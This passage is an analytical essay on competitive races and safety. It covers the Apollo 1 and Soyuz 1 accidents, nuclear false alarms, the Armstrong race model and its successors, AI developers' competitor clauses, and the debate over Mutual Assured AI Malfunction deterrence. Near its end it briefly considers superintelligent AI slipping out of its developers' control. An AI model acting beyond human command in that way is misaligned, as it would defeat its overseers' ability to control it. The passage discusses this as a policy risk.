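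Complacency and haste probably combined to cause the accident. NASA's staff had got used to the oxygen, so someone would have had to stop and ask whether it was safe. They had little time to do that in a programme that was rewriting its test procedure on the morning of the test. The inquiries could prove the complacency from documents showing that nobody had classified the test as dangerous, but it is much harder to prove that someone would have noticed the danger given another month.

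### Soyuz 1, April 1967

Three months later the Soviet Union lost a cosmonaut in a new spacecraft, the Soyuz. All three attempts at an uncrewed test flight had gone wrong. The first spacecraft went out of control in November 1966, and ground controllers had it destroyed. The rocket carrying the second blew up on the launch pad in December. In February 1967 a hole burned through the heat shield of the third, which sank in the Aral Sea.

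The Soviets launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. A second ship with three men aboard was due to follow a day later and dock with his. The Soviet Union had not put anyone in space for two years, while the Americans had flown ten crews, and the leadership wanted a success in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. One of the ship's solar panels failed to open, leaving it short of power. Controllers cancelled the second launch and brought Komarov home on 24 April, but his main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve tangled. He died when the capsule hit the ground.

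The state commission gave a technical explanation, a parachute fault. Engineers later concluded that the second ship probably had the same fault, so the broken solar panel may have saved three lives.

The Soviets put a man in Soyuz, a type of spacecraft that had failed every time it flew, when the obvious step was to wait for one successful uncrewed flight. That is evidence of haste even without the much-repeated story that engineers listed 203 defects before the crewed flight and officials ignored them. The story comes from a single account published decades later, and historians have doubts about it. After the crash, the Soviets flew several uncrewed Soyuz ships before sending up the next cosmonaut in October 1968. However, the earlier tests had not revealed the parachute fault, and another might not have revealed it either.

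### False alarms

Those accidents happened during construction or testing. Nuclear weapons also carried a risk once built, because each country kept missiles ready to launch within minutes in case the other attacked first.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had been running a training exercise on a computer connected to the live system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no sign of an attack, but fighter planes had already taken off. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm because he did not fully trust the system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting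 off clouds for rocket exhaust.

The rivalry explains why an ordinary blunder like the 1979 one was so dangerous, though haste should not be blamed for these mistakes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers how countries choose between winning a competition and avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone. In one of its examples, President Eisenhower secretly allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded. He wanted to make sure they could respond in time, although he knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". Locks that require a code have the opposite effect, because they make an unauthorised launch harder but also slow down an authorised one.

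### The Armstrong model

The historical record shows that people in a race sometimes cut corners, but not how strong the pressure is or what makes it worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study both questions.

In the model, several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows the team down. The winner's AI has a chance s of success and 1 − s of disaster. Only the winner's safety matters, because only the winner turns its system on.

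In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The model leaves out values above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to its rival's victory. Hendrycks and colleagues think real rivals can get uncomfortably close to this, and argue that Cold War competition made both superpowers more willing to risk extinction than defeat.

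Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, teams differ a lot in ability, so skipping precautions seldom changes who wins. If μ is small, the team that takes the biggest risk may win.

How safe the teams are depends on what they know, and the model covers three cases. In each, the teams settle on levels of safety where no team could do better by changing only its own.

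If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level:

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The formula gives the point at which the expected gain and the added risk balance.

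If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

so weak teams take the largest risks. If everyone knows everything, the winner's safety depends on Δ, the gap between the two best teams:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ. Winning that way would get it at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win would get it (1 − e)s. Giving up is the better choice as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

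### A race between two teams

Suppose two teams are complete enemies (e = 1) and μ is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.2.

If neither knows anything, both choose s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1. Team A wins with a perfectly safe system.

If each team knows only its own capability, the formula gives s = x/2, so team A chooses 0.8 and team B chooses 0.6. Team A wins by 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20% chance of disaster.

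If each team knows both capabilities, A knows that its lead is 0.4 and that it can keep a safety level of at most 0.4 and still win. At that level, the chance of disaster is now 60%. The technology and the teams are the same as before, and the only change is that A knows how close B is.

Knowing a rival's capability can also reduce risk. If B's capability were 0.4, the gap would be 1.2, and A could be completely safe once it knew this. If A knew only its own capability, it would still run a 20% risk, because it couldn't rule out a stronger rival.

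The overall risk is the average risk across every pair of capabilities the teams might have. With two complete enemies and μ at 2, the formulas in the paper give a risk of 2²/(3 × 2²) = 1/3 when each team knows only its own capability, and 1/12 − 2/3 + 1 = 5/12 when each knows both. The table shows how the risk changes with other numbers.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
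|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk because teams mind losing less. Extra teams usually raise it, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about how safe its own system would be if it did. The two best teams are also likely to be closer together in capability. But extra teams can lower the risk when μ is large and teams know only their own capabilities, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

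The teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', which counts against the hope that openness will calm a race. Once teams know their own capabilities, it is less clear whether knowing their rivals' makes them safer. In the last row of the table it does, because capability matters little there and teams that can't see their rivals' capabilities take very large risks.

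### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it. In their version, two countries with scores k₁ and k₂ compete, and the first country's chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

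Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity, and m measures how decisive the race is. A country that is ahead by 0.2 has a chance of winning of about 55% when m is 1 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows, the result approaches that of the Armstrong model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain from skipping precautions is more likely to bring victory. Decisiveness also determines whether countries are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which assumes high enmity, this knowledge makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. The finding that openness can increase danger therefore applies mainly to races that small leads can decide. People who think AI will soon improve itself expect this kind of race, so that belief could make developers less careful even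 if it turned out to be wrong.

The model also covers races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both countries then take less care, because each bears the burden of safety measures that partly benefit its rival. A country that fears disaster less also makes its rival less safe, because the rival has to keep up.

Some of the historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their results are unconvincing. They cite the missile gap as a case in which a country took more risks because it privately believed it was far behind. The United States certainly built more missiles because of that belief, but this doesn't show that it built less safe ones. They also say that physicists on all sides kept publishing their work on fission in 1939 and 1940 because the race was not yet decisive, but publishing is a poor measure of safety when the subject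 is how to make a bomb.

Stafford and colleagues add the passage of time to their model of a race. Two countries slowly learn more about a technology, and at each stage they can deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. Their model produces two results that the Armstrong model can't.

A country that has fallen behind takes large risks only if it is hostile enough to its rival and close enough to have a real chance of winning. If it is hopelessly behind, it gives up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support from human players, who chose the unsafe option in a simplified race game more often when they were losing. They also responded to their opponent's last move. This evidence is modest because a laboratory game has no real disasters.

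The second result is that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, the countries hold back from deploying the most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20%, but both always deploy it if that chance is below about 17%. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, though further reductions would lower it. This effect depends on the countries seeing the improvement and trusting it.

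All three models share assumptions that the accidents cast doubt on. They treat each country or team as a single mind that calculates correctly, and they leave out treaties and regulators. Most importantly, they assume that the players know how much danger they are accepting. The managers at Mayak knew when they pulled the fuel out of the reactor, and the people who launched Komarov roughly knew too. But NASA did not choose a level of fire risk for Apollo 1, because it didn't think there was a risk of fire, and nobody chose Bravo's yield of 15 megatons. When a danger is unknown, racing leaves people less time to find it. The models leave this out, so they may understate the harm done by haste. They may also overstate what people can achieve by trying to be careful.

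### Competitors in the safety policies of AI companies

Frontier developers know roughly how capable their competitors are, since each can use the others' products and compare test scores. There are several developers, and the leading ones have similar capabilities. In the Armstrong model, these conditions are bad for safety. The level of enmity between developers is better for safety. It is presumably well below 1, because any sane company would rather lose to a competitor than cause a catastrophe.

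Some AI developers have said in writing that their precautions depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous AI, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

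This is close to what the leader does in the Armstrong model when it knows its rival's capability. Its safety is Δ/e, so it can take more precautions only if its lead is larger. The argument is reasonable for a single company, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them stops.

OpenAI had included a similar clause earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly announce what it was doing. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was milder. It described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would do little good if only one company adopted them.

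These clauses show that competition affects what companies will promise. They are weaker evidence of what companies do, because a company may never use an exemption it has given itself, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work in 2026 while competitors carried on. A promise with an honest exception may also be worth more than an absolute promise that nobody expects the company to keep.

### When competition rewards safety

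The models all assume that safety slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the Armstrong paper, objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make their systems work at all. This is only a forum comment, but it has some merit. An AI system that ignores its instructions is both less safe and less useful. In 2022 OpenAI researchers found that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without that training. The same training also improved the small model's safety by making it more truthful and less likely to produce abusive text.

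Stafford and colleagues accept that competitive advantage and safety can sometimes go together, but argue that they conflict often enough to be worth studying. This is true, but it leaves open how often they conflict.

The Apollo fire delayed NASA longer than building a better hatch and a fireproof cabin would have if work had started in 1965. After the fire, NASA fitted a hatch that opened quickly, removed most of the flammable material and set up a flight safety office independent of the programme's managers. It expected the first crewed flight to be 17 or 18 months late. The estimated cost of the programme rose from $22.7 billion to $23.2 billion, about 2%. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences wanted to keep the deadline as a management tool but said that safety should come first even if target dates slipped. Senators Brooke and Percy added that landing in the 1970s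 would be no disaster. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline.

Hurrying can be a mistake even for someone who only wants to win. The deaths of the Apollo 1 astronauts stopped American crewed flights for well over a year, and the Soyuz 1 crash stopped Soviet ones for a similar period. An AI company whose system caused a serious accident could lose its customers or its permission to operate, and competitors with better safety records would gain.

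Companies also copy each other's good safety practices. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Supporters of Anthropic's approach call this a race to the top. But the clauses about competitors show that companies can also copy each other in weakening their safeguards.

Competition is most likely to reward safety when customers can see the danger and suffer from it themselves. Airlines have to worry about crashes because passengers read about them and can switch to another airline. A developer that reduced the chance of losing control of a superintelligence from 2% to 1% would do enormous good, but customers would find the improvement very hard to detect, and most of the benefit would go to people who weren't its customers. Apollo's managers also had a chance to learn from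 their accident, because the fire killed three people but the people who could redesign the spacecraft survived.

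## Missile defence, mutual deterrence and the risk of preventive attack

The United States and the Soviet Union competed for more than four decades without going to war with each other. Many strategists credit mutual deterrence, in which each side knew it would be destroyed if it attacked the other. Some writers on AI hope a similar fear could stop the United States and China from rushing to superintelligence. Others think trying to create such a fear could start a war.

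### Why a shield can look like a threat

A country with thousands of nuclear weapons may still lack a second-strike capability if an enemy can destroy them before launch. Enough weapons must survive the worst attack, and then reach their targets, to make the attacker regret it. Submarines are especially useful for this because they are hard to find.

In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, used "assured destruction" to mean the ability to destroy an attacker even after absorbing its first strike. The United States then had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers underground, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 bombers. The forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. McNamara estimated that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The rest allowed for losses, because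 he assumed that the Soviets would strike first and destroy many of the weapons.

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radar and interceptor missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. It can alarm a rival because it can be far more useful to a side that strikes first than to one that is attacked, and the rival can't tell whether its owner plans to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and one side builds a defence that can stop 100 warheads. If the other side launches all its missiles, 900 warheads get through. But if the side with the defence attacks first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, its defence can stop all 100 that are left.

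By the mid-1960s the Soviets had started building an ABM system around Moscow. McNamara reported this in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, adding that the Soviets were also deploying protected missiles faster than American intelligence had forecast a year earlier. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, he lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on why defences were dangerous. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Kosygin had taken the more intuitive view in public that February, saying that offensive weapons caused arms races and defences saved lives.

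McNamara made the argument publicly in September 1967, describing a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). If the United States defended the whole country, he said, the Soviets would "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage", and both sides would spend heavily without becoming safer.

In the same speech, McNamara announced that the United States would build an ABM system anyway, a "thin" one to stop China's few missiles. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, a news report of the time, put the cost at $5 billion. McNamara admitted that the grounds for the system were "marginal". TIME's *The ABM* attributed the decision at least as much to domestic politics as to any foreign threat, and repeated a joke that the system was a defence against Republicans. A RAND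 expert told TIME that the system would be useful in negotiations with the Soviets. McNamara thus took the next step in the cycle even though he understood it.

### Multiple warheads and the agreements of 1972

The simplest way to beat a missile defence is to send more warheads than it has interceptors. In 1970 the United States began to deploy the Minuteman III, a missile that carried three warheads and could send each to a different target. In 1971 it put missiles with about ten warheads each on submarines. These warheads are known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

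MIRVs helped preserve second-strike capability against missile defences, but they also made attacking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying each silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use all 100 missiles to destroy 50, leaving itself with none and its enemy with 50. With ten warheads per missile, it could destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and have 80 left. Submarines at sea would still be able to retaliate, but each government could see that it might lose its land-based missiles if it waited.

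On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The second agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

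| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers under the freeze | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed | Up to 710 | Up to 950 |
| Long-range warheads, mid-1972 | About 5,700 | About 2,500 |
| Long-range warheads, early 1979 | About 9,200 | About 5,000 |
| Long-range warheads, September 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 |

The 1990 figures use a later treaty's counting rules, which undercount the weapons on bombers. Even with this undercount, the American total grew by about 85% from 1972 to 1990, and the Soviet total quadrupled.

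The agreements left out MIRVs largely because the United States did not want to give up its lead in them. The Soviets deployed their own from the mid-1970s on larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and American officials worried for years about the safety of their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like. The United States had publicly justified MIRVs mainly as a response to Soviet missile defence, yet both countries kept adding them after agreeing to build almost no defences.

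The ABM Treaty was more successful. Neither country built a nationwide defence while the treaty was in force, so neither had to build extra missiles to get through one. The United States opened its one permitted site in 1975 and closed it within months.

Albert Wohlstetter, a former RAND strategist, denied that the United States was racing at all. In two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*, he compared the Pentagon's 1960s forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with what the Soviets eventually built. The forecasts were usually too low, though people remembered them as too high because of the missile gap. American spending on long-range nuclear forces, adjusted for inflation, and the arsenal's total explosive power had each fallen by more than half from their peaks. If each side were arming in response to an exaggerated view of the other, American forecasts should have been too high and spending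 should have risen.

Wohlstetter's figures are strong evidence against the simplest version of action and reaction, in which every Soviet missile leads to an American one. But while spending and explosive power fell, the number of warheads rose quickly, and that number mattered most for overwhelming a defence or attacking silos. The United States was not racing in every way, but it was competing hard to improve its weapons. Anyone measuring an AI race also has to choose what to measure, since a country could cut its spending on chips while its models rapidly improve.

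The treaties set much tighter limits after the Cold War, but most have since ended. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, though it again counted each bomber as one warhead. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

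### Do arms races lead to war?

The Cold War is only one arms race, so its peaceful ending is weak evidence about arms races in general. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace looked at 99 serious disputes between great powers from the early nineteenth century to the 1960s. For each dispute, he measured how fast the two countries had been increasing their military spending beforehand and multiplied the two rates. If the result was high enough, he counted the two countries as in an arms race.

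| | Dispute led to war | Dispute did not lead to war |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race beforehand | 23 | 5 |
| No arms race beforehand | 3 | 68 |

On these figures, 82% of the disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 4% of the others.

In a 1983 reply, Paul Diehl objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many separate wars, one for each pair of countries, although some of those countries joined only because others were already fighting. He also objected that multiplying the two countries' rates let a huge increase by one count as a race even if the other had barely armed. Diehl counted a build-up only if both countries had raised military spending by an average of at least 8% a year for three years. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a build-up ended in war, far below Wallace's 82%, though this may still be more than the rate for other disputes. Ten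 of the thirteen wars in Diehl's data began without such a build-up.

Wallace and Diehl studied only countries that were already in a dispute. If arms races sometimes deter rivals from starting disputes, this method would miss that effect. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison therefore began with pairs of countries that were long-term rivals between 1816 and 1993, whether or not they had a dispute. They counted an arms race when both rivals increased their military spending or the size of their forces by at least 8% in each of three consecutive years. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to get into disputes and to go to war.

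This is better evidence than Wallace's, though it can't fully separate cause from effect, because governments arm when they expect a war. The result also may not apply to AI. Private companies pay for most of the American effort, so the United States and China could race for years without either country's military budget growing by 8%.

### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a system of deterrence for AI. Hendrycks directs the US-based Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They begin by arguing that if a country's rival were about to build superintelligence, the country would have good reason to stop the project. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if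 it lost control.

They therefore expect states to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects, covertly at first and by military force only if nothing else works. Since every state can foresee this, none should attempt such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to protect.

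The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction. But a country with a second-strike capability threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would have to act first, against a rival that had not attacked anyone and might say it was using AI to cure diseases. This is closer to preventive war than to the retaliation McNamara described.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the ABM Treaty as a model. The superpowers agreed to leave themselves open to attack because it made both safer, and countries could similarly agree not to fortify their AI projects. They could build their largest data centres far from cities, tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked a harmless one by mistake. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models from terrorists and smaller hostile states.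 Engineers would then have the odd task of securing a data centre against everyone except the rival superpower.

### Seeing a project and stopping it

For MAIM to work, a state first has to know when its rival has gone too far. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that AI development has no moment as obvious as a nuclear attack, so a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. It might also hide the work, or do it openly without foreigners understanding how powerful the system has become.

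*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr wrote for RAND in 2025, examines the proposal. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their main objections: that there is no clear threshold for action, that intelligence about the rival's progress would be unreliable, and that the threat is not credible.

In a reply that David Abecassis quotes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Hendrycks suggests that the threshold could be a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He expects such an effort to take months to produce a superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

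Abecassis thinks this would mean acting very late. Other people expect the process to go much faster, and the same systems that write ordinary software could switch to AI research with little warning. Developers often can't predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence agency would find it even harder. He also thinks the argument is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would persuade a rival to allow inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat.

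It is already hard to set a threshold for objecting to a rival's AI work. Zhipu, for example, plans to spend two years on self-improving AI, and it is not obvious when in that period an American president should object.

Spying might solve part of the problem. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (IAPS), argues that China will watch American laboratories closely and that the laboratories' security probably isn't good enough to stop it. But Delaney also says that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might see everything that mattered and still not be alarmed.

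A state that notices a dangerous project must also be able to disrupt it. Abecassis argues that sabotage mostly causes delay, because developers can return to an earlier version of a model and owners can repair or replace machines. Even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium plant, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the policy exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China constantly sabotage each other, and both still progress, but more slowly. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly conclude that deterrence might slow AI down but would not halt it permanently, although they still count deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race.

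Delay may be worth more than Abecassis allows. A reader who defended the paper in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay said that a state fears the gap between its own AI and its rival's, not how good the rival's AI is. On this view, a saboteur doesn't have to stop the leader forever. If the leader is four months ahead, setting it back by four months removes the lead, and so would stealing the model. But the saboteur would have to keep doing this, and the leader would presumably do the same in return.

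The defenders also accept that data centres might become harder to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that moving the largest ones underground would take years longer and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that a rival could interfere during construction. The commenter adds that states which valued the arrangement could agree to keep their projects vulnerable as the technology changed. Such an agreement would need something like a new ABM Treaty, so this is a more modest claim than saying that MAIM is already in place.

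### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A state that could stop its rival might still be deterred by the risk of retaliation. Suppose that Chinese sabotage would cut the chance of American domination from 30% to 20%, but that American retaliation would carry a 2% chance of nuclear war. Sabotage would then be worthwhile for China only if domination would be at least a fifth as bad for it as nuclear war. If sabotage cut the chance of domination only to 29%, domination would have to be at least twice as bad as nuclear war. So doubts about whether sabotage would work are also reasons to doubt that anyone would try it, and American leaders can make the same calculation.

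Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear policy review as warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk an American superintelligence, which may never arrive, than find out whether the warning was serious. The United States could also reject MAIM outright, strengthen its data centres and threaten massive retaliation for any attack on them. Wildeford and Delaney consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated MAIM.

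Abecassis raises a different problem. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which works by convincing a rival that its project will fail. This tends to be calmer than deterrence by punishment, which works by threatening to make the rival suffer even if the project succeeds. But if a country believes it is competing for permanent control of the world, the prospect of a few months' delay won't deter it. Its rival would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

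Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a clear ladder of responses, which each side has explained in advance, would keep a small act of sabotage from growing into a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the milder options could disappear if companies made their systems very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. States could then threaten one another only with missiles, which might make the threat more frightening but less stable.

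An article for the Lowy Institute is more pessimistic. It argues that because the first country to get AGI would win everything, each country has a reason to switch on an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival does. If so, threatening to attack nearly finished projects would increase the danger, because developers would have more reason to hurry through the last stage. But the argument depends on the winner taking everything, and a state with a secure second-strike capability might not lose everything by coming second.

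Some critics have drawn a different lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. This resembles putting missiles on submarines, since a rival gains little by striking first at something it can't destroy. It is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which requires the industry to stay vulnerable. Resilience should make an attack on American data centres less tempting, but it would do nothing to stop an American company from building an AI system it could not control.

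Abecassis would keep the threat but apply it earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of very large numbers of them, because these are easier to detect than a model's abilities. This would mean giving up many of the benefits of AI for a time, and neither government has shown any sign of wanting to do so.

### Would a rival attack?

In a preventive war, a state attacks a rival because it expects the rival to become much more dangerous later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It nevertheless let China test a bomb in 1964, as it had let the Soviet Union test one in 1949. Both cases are encouraging, although neither bomb threatened to take away America's ability to retaliate.

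*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework for judging when AGI might tempt a state to attack. In his newsletter Import AI, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark highlighted the paper's conclusion that the risk is greatest if leaders believe AI will be enormously powerful. People who explain superintelligence to governments in the hope of making them careful may therefore also be giving them a reason to attack.

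For now, disbelief in superintelligence probably makes a preventive attack less likely. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they note that American leaders risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

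In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres in peacetime would be a far bigger step, but planners can no longer treat it as purely theoretical.

Fearon thinks the fear that AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence is mistaken. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI could do this only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

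An attacker striking first would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. The attacker couldn't rehearse the operation, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success. The rival could use decoys, which AI would help it improve. A cyberattack on the rival's weapons control systems might work for a while, but the rival could repair them.

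A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a country can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Fearon suggests that it could smuggle them across a border, as traffickers do with drugs. Russia has already reacted to American missile defences and the end of the ABM Treaty by developing, among other things, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. This follows the pattern of action and reaction that McNamara described in his speech more than thirty years earlier.

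A country could not make its rival's nuclear weapons irrelevant just by growing much richer. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker country can therefore win a nuclear crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

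People who think AI could defeat nuclear deterrence can always imagine a more powerful AI, such as one that could control the minds of a rival's generals. Fearon reasonably replies that if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, nobody could trust even their own government with it, and the sensible policy would be to stop everyone from building it. People who want to race must therefore assume a superintelligence strong enough to defeat nuclear deterrence but weak enough for the government that owns it to control.

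Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can set such limits in advance. They point out that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily unlikely, and cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. They also warn that leaders who wrongly feared a disarming strike might be quicker to fire in a crisis. Fearon's argument would then be right about the weapons, but it would offer little reassurance unless the leaders on both sides believed it.

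If they did believe it, both the race and a preventive attack would lose much of their appeal, because coming second would no longer mean submission. But Fearon is writing about what one state could do to another, and says he has no considered view on AI systems acting on their own. A government could accept his argument about submarines and still want to stop its rival's project for fear that the rival would lose control of its AI. Even if the government's nuclear weapons deterred the rival's leaders, they might not deter an AI that those leaders could no longer command.

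## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the problem of cheating

A government that gives up a dangerous weapon has to worry that its rival will make the same promise and break it, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a worldwide ban. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest germ warfare programme in history. This is one of the best examples for people who think an AI treaty with China would be naive.

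### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological and chemical weapons in war but let countries make and keep them. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s and the United States since 1943. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and do only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that these weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also had little use for them, because germs take days to work and drift with the wind, and its nuclear weapons could already deter an attack.

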